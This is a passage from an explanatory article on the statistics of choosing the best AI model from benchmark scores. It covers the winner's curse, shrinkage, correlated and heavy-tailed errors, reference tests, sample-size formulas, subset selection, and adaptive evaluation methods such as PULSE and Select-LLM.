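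Even a single challenger can produce a winner's curse if the company looks only at challengers that win. Suppose the error in a measured lead has a standard deviation of 1.94 points and a challenger is truly 1.94 points worse than the current model. A formula in Hu and Tang's paper implies that when the challenger comes out ahead, its measured lead is too high by an average of 3.0 points, so it appears about 1 point better than the current model.

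### When shrinking the scores changes the pick

The formula μ + r²(x − μ) also corrects for the winner's curse. It moves each score toward the mean, and moves noisier scores further, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. In the 500-task example with ten candidates, a typical top score is 79.3%, and shrinkage lowers it to 77.2%, the pick's expected true accuracy.

An evaluator can estimate the quantities in the formula from the test itself. The average score estimates μ, and the variance of the candidates' scores minus the error variance s² estimates t². Hu and Tang used a similar method on rewrites each tested on 16 items. Before shrinkage, the winners' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average. After shrinkage, it was within 0.6 points of the advantage on separate items. Estimates from a single run were much less reliable.

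If every score has the same noise and shrinks toward the same mean, shrinkage cannot change which candidate is picked. It multiplies every candidate's distance from the mean by the same positive number, so the order stays the same.

Shrinkage can change the order of candidates when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose model A scores 80% on 50 tasks and model B scores 78% on 500, in the same pool with a mean of 75% and t of 2 points. A's r² is 0.10, so its score shrinks to 75.5%. B's r² is 0.52, so its score shrinks to 76.5%, which makes B the better choice. Picking the highest raw score favours candidates with short tests, because their scores vary more. Shrinkage can also change the order when the evaluator has good reason to use different means, such as when one family of models has usually done better on similar work.

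Shrinkage can also change the decision whether to replace an existing system. Suppose new versions are on average 3 points worse than the current model, whose performance the company knows precisely, and t and s are as before. Under a rule that Hu and Tang derive, the company should switch only if the measured lead exceeds 3·s²/t², or 2.8 points. A smaller lead is more likely to be a lucky score than a real improvement. This rule is best for one decision with fresh test items and known values of μ, t and s. When Hu and Tang tried a version of it over many rounds with the same items, it did no better than accepting every measured improvement.

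### Correlated errors

The calculations so far assume that the candidates' errors are independent. Candidates usually attempt the same tasks, however, so they share part of the error, and that part doesn't affect which one is chosen. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the formulas still hold with s replaced by s·√(1 − ρ).

Wang found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a ρ of about 0.5. In the ten-candidate example, s then falls from 1.94 to 1.37 points, the gain rises from 2.2 to 2.5, regret falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and inflation falls from 2.1 to 1.2. Viakhirev and colleagues found that sharing a fixed budget of questions reduced the winner's excess over the best candidate by a median factor of 4.9 across all their comparisons, partly because each candidate answered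 more questions.

Errors that only some candidates share are more harmful. If a grader favors one vendor's writing style, all of that vendor's models get higher scores, and the pick will probably be one of them. Entering more of the vendor's models makes this more likely. Near-copies also add less to the gain than the formula predicts, because e(k) assumes that each new candidate is an independent draw.

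### Heavy tails

A normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. This is a reasonable assumption for the sampling error in a 500-task test, but leaked answers or a broken grader can raise one candidate's score by far more than sampling error would.

Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of having seen the answers, regardless of its true performance, and that seeing them adds 20 points to its score. The other assumptions are the same as in the original example. With ten candidates, there is a 10% chance that at least one has seen the answers, and the pick's expected gain falls from 2.2 to 2.0 points. With a hundred candidates, that chance is 63%, and the expected gain falls from 3.6 to 1.6 points, which is lower than with ten.

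Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse this problem for systems that generate many answers and keep the one rated highest by a reward model, a model trained to score answers. They assume that true quality has an upper limit and that scoring errors are independent of quality. With normally distributed errors, the true quality of the chosen answer keeps approaching that limit as candidates are added. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, quality stops improving at a level above the average. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, quality eventually falls back to the average, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a very large error than from high quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for candidates whose scores exceed a rising threshold, though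 the scores of the two reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed.

The decline may begin only in a very large pool. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, the pick got worse within 512 candidates when errors followed a t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but not when they followed one with 30, which is closer to normal. An evaluator who sees results improve up to 100 candidates therefore cannot assume they will keep improving up to 1,000. On real sets of answers, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The researchers also produced one in mathematics by hiding the question from a reward model. The share of correct picks then peaked at 4 candidates and fell 6 percentage points by 256.

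Normally distributed errors can cause the same trouble if the weakest candidates have the noisiest scores. The top score in a large pool then tends to come from a weak candidate with a large error, and the pick can be worse than a random choice. In one simulation where this kind of noise lowered the quality of the pick, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

The shape of the error distribution matters less when the pool is fairly small. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that if errors are independent and have the same standard deviation s, the winner's expected inflation cannot exceed s·√((k − 1)/2) for k candidates, whatever the distribution. For ten candidates, this limit is 2.1s, compared with at most 1.5s for normal errors. For a hundred, it is 7.0s, compared with at most 2.5s for normal errors.

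McLatchie and Vehtari offer a check for pools of at least ten candidates. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the highest scores, measured relative to a baseline model. If the fit suggests infinite variance, they recommend replacing the normal formula with slower methods that repeat the whole selection on different parts of the data.

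## Finding out which candidate was really best

Measuring regret or true rank requires a reference that stands in for true performance. There are five main kinds:

| Reference | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A larger held-out test | How the pick compares with other candidates on new tasks | Small differences, unless the test is very large |
| Random halves of one test | The same, without new data | How well the full-size test chooses, and faults in the whole benchmark |
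| A simulation calibrated to real data | Exact regret, true rank and probability of correct selection | Anything its assumptions leave out |
| Full-scale training of every option | Whether small trials pointed to the right recipe | Luck in training, unless each option gets several runs |
| Results in use | Performance on the real work | The rejected candidates, unless they also get some of the work |

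Results in use are closest to what the company cares about, but they may come too late. Bartoš and Martinková point out that in hiring and grant-making, success may lie too far in the future to measure, and people may not agree on what counts as success. A software company can measure success more easily. For example, it could send a random tenth of its bugs to the runner-up for a few months and compare its repairs with those of the chosen system.

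A fresh test of the models that two selection procedures pick gives an unbiased comparison of the procedures, even if nobody knows which candidate is best. If procedure A picks a model with a true accuracy of 78% and procedure B picks one with 77%, A's regret is 1 point lower, however good the best candidate is. A fresh test of the pick and the current model likewise shows what the company gained by switching. In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shah and Li (2026) study systems that generate several answers and keep the one a judge scores highest. Scoring the winner once more is enough for an unbiased estimate of its quality by that judge's standards. Regret itself is harder to measure because it also requires the true performance of the best candidate.

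### Mistaking the best reference score for the truth

The most common mistake is treating the highest score on the reference test as the best candidate's true performance. The difference between that score and the selected candidate's score on the same test is the *selection gap*. On average, the winner's curse makes this gap larger than regret.

Suppose a team picks one of 20 candidates and then runs all 20 on a reference test of 1,000 new tasks. Every candidate has a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. Each reference score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points. The pick scores 80% on average, because the team didn't use the reference test to choose it. The highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above 80%, at about 82.4%. The selection gap therefore averages about 2.4 points, although the true regret is zero because all the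 candidates are equally accurate. Reducing the average gap to half a point would take about 22,000 tasks.

The bias is smaller when the candidates' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap in this example would average 1.7 points. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured selection gaps in automated searches for machine learning models on 58 datasets. The average gap grew from 0.11 points with 2 candidates to 0.27 with 80. A formula based on each model's own standard error overstated the effect, because all the models were tested on the same data and shared much of their error.

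In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) show how much of an apparent gap can be luck. They trained a vision-language model five times with different random seeds and collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as solved if a version got it right at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to solve 11.3 percentage points more problems than using the best single version. They then shuffled the answers among the five versions within each problem, which removes any real difference between versions, and the gap still averaged 9.6 points. When they chose versions using eight of the answers and scored them on the other eight, the gap fell to 2.0 points.

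An evaluator can run the same check on a selection study by shuffling the candidates' results within each task. If the shuffled gap is about as large as the original, the study offers little evidence of real regret. However, subtracting the shuffled gap from the original is not a reliable correction. In simulations by Cakiroglu and colleagues with true gaps of at least 2 points, the difference recovered only 14 to 35% of the true gap.

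*Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (2026) reviews research on choosing the best algorithm for each problem and finds that references chosen in hindsight are a standard point of comparison. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) raises a concern about such references for systems that send each query to one of several language models. The reference is chosen after seeing the models' answers, which a real system cannot do.

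A third set of tasks removes the upward bias. The team chooses a candidate using the first set, finds the top scorer on the second, and compares those two candidates on the third, which influenced neither choice. With 20 equally good candidates, the average difference on the third set is zero, as it should be.

When the candidates differ, this method tends to underestimate regret, because the top scorer on the second set may not be the best candidate. If the first two sets are the same size and the team takes the top scorer on each, the two choices are equally good on average. The measured regret then averages zero, whatever the true regret is. The second set therefore has to be much larger than the first.

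These two biases are general. Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the top score, on average, matches or overstates the best candidate's true performance. Choosing a candidate on one set and scoring it on another understates that performance, on average, whenever an inferior candidate has some chance of coming first. No estimator is unbiased in every case, but the two methods can give estimates on either side of the true value. In the earlier example of ten candidates and 500 tasks, true regret is 0.9 points. With a second set of 5,000 tasks, the three-set method would give 0.7 points on average and the selection gap 1.0.

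### Running a split-half study

Few teams have 5,000 spare tasks. A team with one test can still measure how much its procedure gains over the current model, or compare two procedures, by splitting the test repeatedly:

1. Make a table with one row per task and one column per candidate. Keep the candidates, their recorded answers and the grades fixed throughout.
2. Divide the rows at random into two halves, keeping each row whole so that all candidates face the same tasks. Balance the halves by type of task. Xu and colleagues, for example, balanced the code repositories that the SWE-bench tasks came from. If the system will have to work on unfamiliar repositories, put each repository entirely in one half instead.
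3. Run the whole selection procedure on the first half, including its rule for breaking ties, and record the pick.
4. On the second half, record the pick's score minus the current model's score. To compare two procedures, record the difference between their picks.
5. Repeat with at least 200 random splits. Report the average difference and how often each candidate was the pick.

The usual standard error, the standard deviation across splits divided by the square root of their number, is misleading here. It measures how precisely the result has been averaged over splits of the same tasks, not how much the result would change with new tasks. In Xu and colleagues' study of SWE-bench Verified, the winner on one half scored 1.96 points lower on the other half on average, with a standard error of 0.24. Running 20,000 splits instead of 200 would reduce that error to about 0.02, but the benchmark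 would still have only 500 tasks.

To measure the wider uncertainty, Shah and Li recommend computing one estimate for each independent dataset and basing the interval on how much those estimates vary. A study of 14 unrelated benchmarks then has 14 observations, however many times it splits each one. A team with a single benchmark can simulate many similar ones and run the split-half study on each.

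Choosing on half the test is also noisier than choosing on all of it. In the ten-candidate example, choosing on 250 tasks instead of 500 raises regret from 0.9 to 1.3 points. Reusing the data cannot fully solve this. Shah and Li prove that a table with K independent scores per candidate allows an unbiased evaluation of choosing on fewer than K scores, but never of choosing on all K. A team could choose on 400 tasks and judge on 100, which is closer to the full procedure but makes each judgment noisier.

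Another option is to choose on 125 tasks and then on 250, and extrapolate to 500. Larger tests usually lead to better choices, but not always. In one of Shah and Li's examples, two candidates have true scores of 0 and 0.5, and each measurement is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Comparing one measurement of each candidate identifies the better one 75% of the time, but comparing averages of two measurements does so only 69% of the time.

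### Running a calibrated simulation

A simulation can measure regret directly, because the evaluator sets the true performances. Xu and colleagues built one to resemble SWE-bench Verified. They assumed that

P(candidate j solves task i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aⱼ + dᵢ)))

where aⱼ is the candidate's ability and dᵢ is how easy the task is. They fitted this model to the 472 tasks that some systems solved and others did not. The easiness values had a standard deviation of 2.65, so a task one standard deviation easier than average raises a 50% chance of success to 93%.

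A candidate's true performance is its chance of success averaged over the distribution of task easiness. For each simulated test, the evaluator draws new easiness values and then a pass or fail for every candidate on every task. The candidates share these easiness values, so their errors are correlated, as on a real test. The evaluator then applies the selection procedure to the simulated results, looks up the pick's true performance, and records its regret, its true rank and whether it was the best. The abilities, the spread of easiness and the numbers of tasks and candidates stay fixed across runs.

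Xu and colleagues ran 100 simulated benchmarks and estimated the winner's inflation with a standard error of 0.14 points. Estimating the probability that the procedure picks the best candidate takes more runs. If it does so about half the time, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 10,000 runs give 0.5. The extra runs take little compute because they don't involve running any AI models.

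Using the observed scores as the true performances makes the simulated candidates too easy to tell apart, because error widens the spread of the scores. In the ten-candidate example, the simulation would show an average gain of 3.5 points over a random choice, when the real gain is 2.2. Shrinking the scores until their spread matches the estimated spread of true performance corrects this. In the example, each score's distance from the mean is multiplied by 0.72. Xu and colleagues used the fitted abilities without such an adjustment, so their simulated leading systems are probably somewhat easier to separate than the real ones.

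The formula also assumes that candidates differ only in general ability, so it can't account for a model that is unusually good at one kind of bug. An evaluator should therefore deliberately break the assumptions and see whether the conclusions change. Bartoš and Martinková tested their formula for selection errors on normal data, skewed abilities, data where 10% of applicants had their ratings reversed, and data where some raters were harsher than others, running each setting 1,000 times.

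### Near-ties and the ordinary bootstrap

Many evaluators use the bootstrap to see how secure a winner is. They draw 500 tasks with replacement from the 500 in the test, rank the candidates again, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often each one comes first. This works well when the candidates are far apart, but it can badly overstate how secure the winner is when they are nearly tied, because the luck in the original scores carries over into every resample as if it were a real difference.

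Suppose two candidates are equally good, and let z be the first one's observed lead divided by its standard error. In repeated tests, z follows a standard normal distribution. The bootstrap centres its resamples on the observed lead, so the first candidate wins a share Φ(z) of them. A new test would favour each candidate half the time, but that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. In one test out of ten, one of the two candidates wins more than 95% of the resamples. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the observed lead and its standard error shrink at the same rate.

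*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) proves a general version of this result. In its example of five equally good candidates, one scores a standard error too high. That candidate's average rank should be 3, but the bootstrap puts it at 1.95. The bootstrap also underestimates the variance of the rank, giving 1.4 instead of 2.

A common remedy is to draw fewer tasks in each resample, so that the extra noise outweighs small leads that arose by chance. If the leader is ahead by 1.645 standard errors, it wins 95% of ordinary bootstrap resamples, but 70% of resamples with a tenth as many tasks. Hall and Miller applied this method to a ranking of 75 Australian schools, drawing 35.5% of each school's exam results, and the intervals for the schools' ranks became 58% longer on average. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the winner's score was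 1.41 points too high. Correcting it with the ordinary bootstrap reduced the error to 0.46 points, and using smaller resamples reduced it to 0.21.

Smaller resamples can also hide real differences. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true accuracies of 50% and 60%. The better model almost always wins on the full 500 tasks, but it came first in 96.9% of resamples of 268 tasks and only 80.8% of resamples of 41. Hall and Miller show that the method can still fail when the true differences are about as large as the noise, which is common among leading AI models. In that case, a calibrated simulation with several assumed gaps is safer.

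### When the reference differs from the intended use

Suppose the ten candidates' true accuracies on the benchmark and on the company's own bugs have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7. In the normal model, choosing by scores on 500 benchmark tasks gives a regret of 1.5 points on the company's bugs, compared with 0.9 on the benchmark. Even with unlimited benchmark tasks, regret on the company's bugs would be 0.9 points. This is why Bartoš and Martinková treat error rates based only on the consistency of ratings as lower bounds. Those error rates leave out mistakes caused by ratings that measure the wrong quality.

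The reference may cover a different population of tasks from the one the system will face in use. Tau2 Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, has 114 scenarios covering three types of problem. When Xu and colleagues resampled the scenarios individually, the leading model came first 94.3% of the time. When they let all the scenarios of one type become easier or harder together, it came first 75.5% of the time. Three types are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop suggests that the model's lead is less secure if customers start bringing other kinds of problem.

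A company could also split its bugs by date, choosing a model on bugs from before July and judging the choice on bugs from July onward. Splitting them randomly would mix the two periods and hide any change between them. Newer bugs are also less likely to have been in a model's training data.

A reference test that uses the same grader as the validation set will have the same grading biases, so both tests may pick the same wrong candidate. To check for this, people could regrade a sample of answers from each leading candidate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses human-labelled answers to estimate how often an AI judge wrongly passes or fails a response, then accounts for those errors. It proves that estimating the error rates always gives less statistical power than knowing them exactly, though a larger labelled sample reduces the loss. When choosing between models, the sample should be large enough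 to estimate the judge's error rates for each model separately.

### Reporting results under several plausible truths

A test of ten candidates gives only a rough estimate of how much they truly differ, and usually no estimate of how well the benchmark matches the intended use. An evaluator can report the results under several assumptions instead of choosing one. For ten candidates and 500 tasks, with independent errors, the normal model gives:

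| Assumed truth | Gain over average candidate | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates equally good | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 1 point | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of 2 points | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Standard deviation of 4 points | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of 2 points, correlation of 0.7 with intended use | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Here regret never exceeds 0.9 points, whatever the spread, as long as the benchmark matches the intended use. The company would therefore learn more from checking whether the benchmark matches the use than from refining its estimate of the spread. If it can say how likely each row is, it can also report a weighted average, but it should still show the worst row.

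*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) shows how an evaluator can report rare but large losses as well as the average. It compares rules for choosing between two methods of fitting a statistical model on 7,004 datasets. It reports average regret as the error rate multiplied by the average regret when the choice is wrong, and also plots regret from the 90th to the 99.5th percentile. Always using one of the two methods gave lower regret at most of these percentiles, but was more prone to extreme losses.

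## Planning a test that will select well

Most evaluators use however many tasks the benchmark contains. They could instead decide the smallest difference between candidates that matters to them, then calculate how many tasks they need to detect it. The statistical field of ranking and selection has formulas for this, as well as methods for reporting which candidates could still be the best after a test that was too small, and for shifting effort to the closest contenders while a test is running.

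### How many tasks a reliable choice needs

A procedure meets Bechhofer's guarantee if it picks the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α whenever that candidate leads all the others by a margin of at least δ. His own procedure runs every candidate on n tasks and picks the one with the highest score.

The evaluator has to make n large enough for the hardest pool that the guarantee covers, which Bechhofer called the least favourable configuration. In this pool the best candidate leads by exactly δ and all the others are tied behind it, so each of them has the greatest possible chance of overtaking it by luck. Hong and colleagues derive the number of tasks each candidate then needs:

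n = 2h²σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the result on one task. The constant h depends on α and on the number of candidates, k. If k − 1 standard normal variables have a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the largest of them is below h with probability 1 − α. The variables are correlated because the best candidate is part of every comparison, so if it scores low by chance, all the other candidates do better against it.

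Suppose two systems have accuracies of about 75%, and the company wants a 95% chance of picking the better one if it leads by 2 points. Then σ² is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, h is 1.645, and n is 2 × 1.645² × 0.1875 / 0.02², or about 2,540 tasks for each system. With 500 tasks each, the chance of picking the better system is 77%. With ten systems, h rises to 2.417 and each system needs about 5,480 tasks. With 500 tasks each, the chance of picking the best of the ten in the least favourable pool is 35%.

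These figures assume that the systems' errors are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, as in the earlier formula for shared tasks, σ² becomes σ²(1 − ρ). Wang's typical value of 0.5 therefore halves the number of tasks:

| Candidates | h | Tasks each, independent errors | Tasks each, shared tasks with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.645 | 2,540 | 1,270 |
| 10 | 2.417 | 5,480 | 2,740 |
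| 100 | 3.045 | 8,690 | 4,350 |

The number of tasks needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2017) gives a new proof of this older result. The margin matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of tasks. To detect a 1-point lead among ten candidates on shared tasks, the company would need about 11,000 tasks.

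Real candidates rarely have equal correlations, since two models from one vendor usually fail on more of the same tasks than two unrelated models do. A slightly more cautious formula avoids this assumption. It divides the allowed error equally among the k − 1 comparisons with the best candidate (a Bonferroni correction) and uses the variance v of the task-by-task difference between two candidates:

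n = z²v/δ²

For ten candidates and 95% confidence, z is 2.54. If the largest v for any pair is 0.1875, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, each candidate needs about 3,020 tasks instead of 2,740. An evaluator can estimate v from a pilot of a few hundred tasks. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, so 3,000 bugs from a dozen repositories would provide less information than 3,000 independent tasks.

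Hong and colleagues note that Bechhofer's procedure also guarantees a good selection in every pool, including those with ties. With 2,740 shared tasks, the company therefore has at least a 95% chance of picking a candidate within 2 points of the best, whatever the true accuracies are.

A test sized for the least favourable pool may still cost more than it is worth. In the earlier example of ten candidates whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, choosing on 500 shared tasks gives an expected regret of 0.5 points, and choosing on 2,740 lowers it to 0.1. If each point is worth $20,000 a year, as in the bug-repair example, the larger test gains the company a little over $8,000 a year, or 37 cents for each of the 22,400 extra runs. Running a short question may cost less than that, but agent tasks cost much more. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank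 Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites a cost of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark of a few hundred questions for AI assistants.

### Naming a set of plausible winners

An evaluator who can only afford 500 tasks can still say which candidates might be the best. The statistician Shanti Gupta described a method for this, called subset selection, in a 1965 paper:

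1. Run every candidate on the same n tasks.
2. Calculate an allowance w = hσ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), using the same h as in Bechhofer's formula.
3. Keep every candidate whose score is within w of the top score.

The resulting set contains the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α. This holds whatever the candidates' true performances are, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose a margin. For ten candidates on 500 shared tasks, w is 4.7 points. With 2,740 tasks it would be 2 points, the same as the margin in Bechhofer's formula.

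A large set means that the test has ruled out few candidates. It does not show that the remaining ones are equally good, because a short test produces a large set even when the candidates differ a lot. If all ten were equal, an average of 9.5 of them would stay in the set. The company can choose from the set by price or speed, or test only its members further. If it tests further and wants 95% confidence overall, it should divide the allowed 5% error between the two stages.

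Gupta's set doesn't show how much the company might lose by picking a particular member. Multiple comparisons with the best, a method that the statistician Jason Hsu developed in the 1980s, answers that question. For each candidate, let D be its score minus the highest score among the others. The interval for its true lead over the best of the others runs from

min(0, D − w) to max(0, D + w)

and all the intervals are correct together with a probability of at least 1 − α. Suppose the top three of the ten candidates score 80%, 78% and 74%:

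| Candidate | Score | D | 95% interval for its true lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | +2 | −2.7 to +6.7 |
| B | 78 | −2 | −6.7 to +2.7 |
| C | 74 | −6 | −10.7 to 0 |

C's upper limit is zero, so the test has ruled it out, along with everything that scored lower. A and B could each be the best, and they make up Gupta's set. The lower limits show how large the regret could be. A is at most 2.7 points worse than the best candidate, and B is at most 6.7 points worse. A company that prefers B because it is cheaper can decide whether the saving justifies that risk. If A's lower limit were zero, the test would have shown that A was the best.

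These intervals are narrower than those from comparing every pair. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, and a standard method that covers them all would need an allowance of 6.1 points instead of 4.7. The extra comparisons matter only for ranking the candidates below the best one.

### Dropping weak candidates during the test

A fixed test spends as much on hopeless candidates as on the leaders. Sequential elimination saves money by dropping candidates as soon as they fall far enough behind. Hong and colleagues describe a widely used version that Kim and Nelson published in 2001. With ten candidates, a 2-point margin and 95% confidence, it works like this:

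1. Run all ten candidates on the same first batch of n₀ tasks, here 100.
2. For each pair, calculate S², the variance of the difference between their results on each task.
3. Calculate the constant h² = (n₀ − 1) × [(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1], which here is 9.42. (This h is different from Bechhofer's.)
4. After n tasks, drop any candidate that trails another surviving candidate by more than W = (δ/2) × (h²S²/(δ²n) − 1), or by any amount once W reaches zero.
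5. If more than one candidate remains, run all the survivors on another task and return to step 4. Otherwise, pick the survivor.

If S² is 0.1875 for every pair, W falls from 43 points after 100 tasks to 7.8 after 500, 3.4 after 1,000 and 1.2 after 2,000, and reaches zero at about 4,420. The early thresholds are large because the procedure checks the scores after every task. If an evaluator applied an ordinary 5% significance test that often, the best candidate would have many chances to be eliminated during a run of bad luck.

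How many runs early elimination saves depends on the gaps between candidates. If scores stay close to true performance, a candidate g points behind the leader drops out after about 4,420/(1 + g) tasks. Suppose one rival is 2 points behind the leader, three are 5 points behind and five are 10 points behind. The weakest five drop out after about 400 tasks, the next three after about 740, and the runner-up after about 1,470. The whole test takes about 7,200 runs, compared with 27,400 for a fixed test of 2,740 tasks. But if two candidates are nearly tied, the test can take longer than the fixed one, because both may need more than 4,000 tasks.

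Procedures like this one often test more than they need to. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier, 2015) cites research that identified the main reason, which is that real pools are usually easier than the least favourable one. No procedure with Bechhofer's guarantee can avoid this. The second reason is the Bonferroni correction, which becomes more wasteful as the number of candidates grows.

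The Bayes-inspired procedure avoids the correction. It assumes that the best candidate leads all the others by exactly δ and calculates each candidate's probability of being the best. It stops when one candidate's probability passes a threshold, which starts at 95% in this example, and drops a candidate whose probability falls below 0.57%. In simulations it needed far fewer samples than Kim and Nelson's procedure, especially with many candidates.

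### Dividing a fixed budget

Optimal computing budget allocation starts from a total number of runs instead of a required confidence level. The evaluator tests all the candidates briefly, estimates how far each is behind the leader, and gives the next batch of runs mostly to those close behind. The process then repeats until the budget runs out. In the standard formula, each trailing candidate gets runs in proportion to

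(variance of its results) / (its gap to the leader)²

When the variances are equal, the leader's share of the runs is the square root of the sum of the other candidates' squared shares. With 5,000 runs and the pool from the elimination example, the leader gets about 1,910 runs and the runner-up about 1,840. Each candidate 5 points behind gets about 290, and each one 10 points behind gets 73.

This allocation is meant to maximise the probability of correct selection, but it hardly helps with a budget this small. If every candidate had its own tasks, equal testing would pick the best one 74% of the time. The formula would raise this only to 75%, even if the evaluator knew the true gaps, because a weak candidate with just 73 tasks can easily get a lucky score. Equal testing on 500 shared tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, would pick the best candidate 84% of the time. An adaptive test should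 therefore use the same tasks in the same order for all candidates wherever possible, as Kim and Nelson's procedure does.

Machine learning researchers call this problem *best-arm identification*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Harding and Kandasamy describe its two traditional forms. The goal is either to choose as well as possible from a given number of runs (fixed budget) or to reach a stated error rate with as few runs as possible (fixed confidence). A common measure of difficulty for both is the sum of 1/gap² over all the inferior candidates, where the gap is how far a candidate trails the best one. A rival 1 point behind therefore adds as much difficulty as 25 rivals 5 points behind.

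### Adaptive tests of language models

UCB-E is a fixed-budget algorithm that several recent studies use as a baseline. It always tests the model with the highest optimistic score, which is the model's score so far plus a bonus of √(a/n), where n is the number of questions the model has answered and a is a setting. Models with high scores or few answers therefore get more questions.

Tolochinsky and colleagues built PULSE on top of UCB-E. It saves model calls by predicting answers:

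1. Fit a statistical model to older language models' results, to learn which questions tend to be hard for the same models.
2. Run each new model on 64 random questions and predict its results on the rest.
3. Find the model with the highest optimistic score and run it on 64 questions it has not yet seen.
4. Use the differences between predicted and actual results to correct the bias in that model's estimated score. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out, updating the predictions at intervals.

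If the predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the actual results, they can roughly halve the variance of the estimate. The researchers tested PULSE on stored results from about 2,200 models on two sets of questions, with 12,000 and 9,500 questions. They also built pools of 1,000 models in which the top two differed by 1, 2 or 3 points. To identify the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E. The correction in step 4 was essential, because a version that treated predictions as real results did worse than UCB-E, which made no predictions.

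Other methods save human work instead of model calls. They assume that every candidate has already answered every question, and they reduce the number of correct answers, or labels, that people must provide for grading. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) proposes Select-LLM, which labels the questions on which the models most likely to be best disagree most. After each label, it raises that probability for the models whose answers were closest to the correct one. The paper compares Select-LLM with five other methods on 23 datasets, using stored answers from 156 models. To identify the best model every time, Select-LLM needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

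Select-LLM picked less well when it stopped early. The researchers also measured the loss that each method exceeded in only 5% of trials, using the budgets at which Select-LLM found the best model 70% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Select-LLM's loss was 14.4% of the best model's score, while the other methods' losses were between 2.0% and 2.6%. Select-LLM had the lowest loss, or tied for it, on 10 of the 23 datasets at these budgets, and on 18 at the budgets where it found the best model 90% of the time. A team that plans to stop early and worries about bad picks should therefore not judge the method by how often it finds the best model.

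Scores on the labelled questions are also poor estimates of accuracy, because Select-LLM chooses questions that divide the leading models. Online LLM Picker, the method in *Which LLM to pick?*, decides at random whether to label each question as it arrives. The probability of labelling depends on how much the models disagree and how uncertain the winner is. The method then corrects the bias by giving more weight to labelled questions that were unlikely to be chosen.

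On ten datasets with more than 130 models, Online LLM Picker identified the best model with up to 71.67% fewer labels than its closest competitor. It also reduced regret, which in this study means the total loss from using its current choice on each new question, by a factor of up to 2.51. But when the goal was only to get within 2.5% of the best score, it needed 20% more labels than the best alternative on one dataset and 28% more on another.

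*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method for choosing among models that sort items into categories. CODA treats the candidates' combined answer as a provisional label for each item and uses it to estimate how often each model confuses one category with another. It then selects the item whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, a person labels that item, and CODA updates its estimates. Kay and colleagues measured its regret on 26 tasks. On more than half of them, it found a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. It did better than earlier methods on 18 of the 26.

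*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide human graders' time among translation systems. Its simplest method picks the next system to grade with probability proportional to 1/rank in the current ranking. With 15 systems, the leader gets about 30% of the grading and the last system 2%, compared with 6.7% each under an even split.

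The researchers replayed 37 past evaluation campaigns containing 290,000 human ratings and scored the results with a version of Kendall's tau that gives most weight to the top places. The new method averaged 0.951, compared with 0.924 for equal grading. Successive rejects, a standard fixed-budget algorithm that drops the lowest scorer after each round, reached 0.949, so most of the gain came from concentrating ratings on the leading systems, which both methods do. The main comparison measured only rankings, so it doesn't show how much better the top-ranked system was. In live use, graders who see mostly good translations may also become stricter as the campaign goes on, an effect that a replay can't show.

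Some evaluators must compare models that differ in price using only votes on which of two answers is better. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) presents a fixed-confidence algorithm for this case. Its cost approaches the lowest possible as the allowed error rate approaches zero. The algorithm assumes that one model would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, which held in the real datasets the researchers checked.

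The five studies that report savings all treat the model that scores best on the full set of questions as the right answer. An adaptive method that always finds the winner of a 500-question test therefore chooses only as well as the full test. For ten candidates in the least favourable pool, with a 2-point lead and a correlation of 0.5, both pick the truly best model only about half the time. Adaptive methods help most when the evaluator uses the savings to draw on a larger set of questions.

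### Ties, correlated errors and when to stop

Close races and shared errors are normal among AI models, but many of these methods come with proofs that exclude one or the other:

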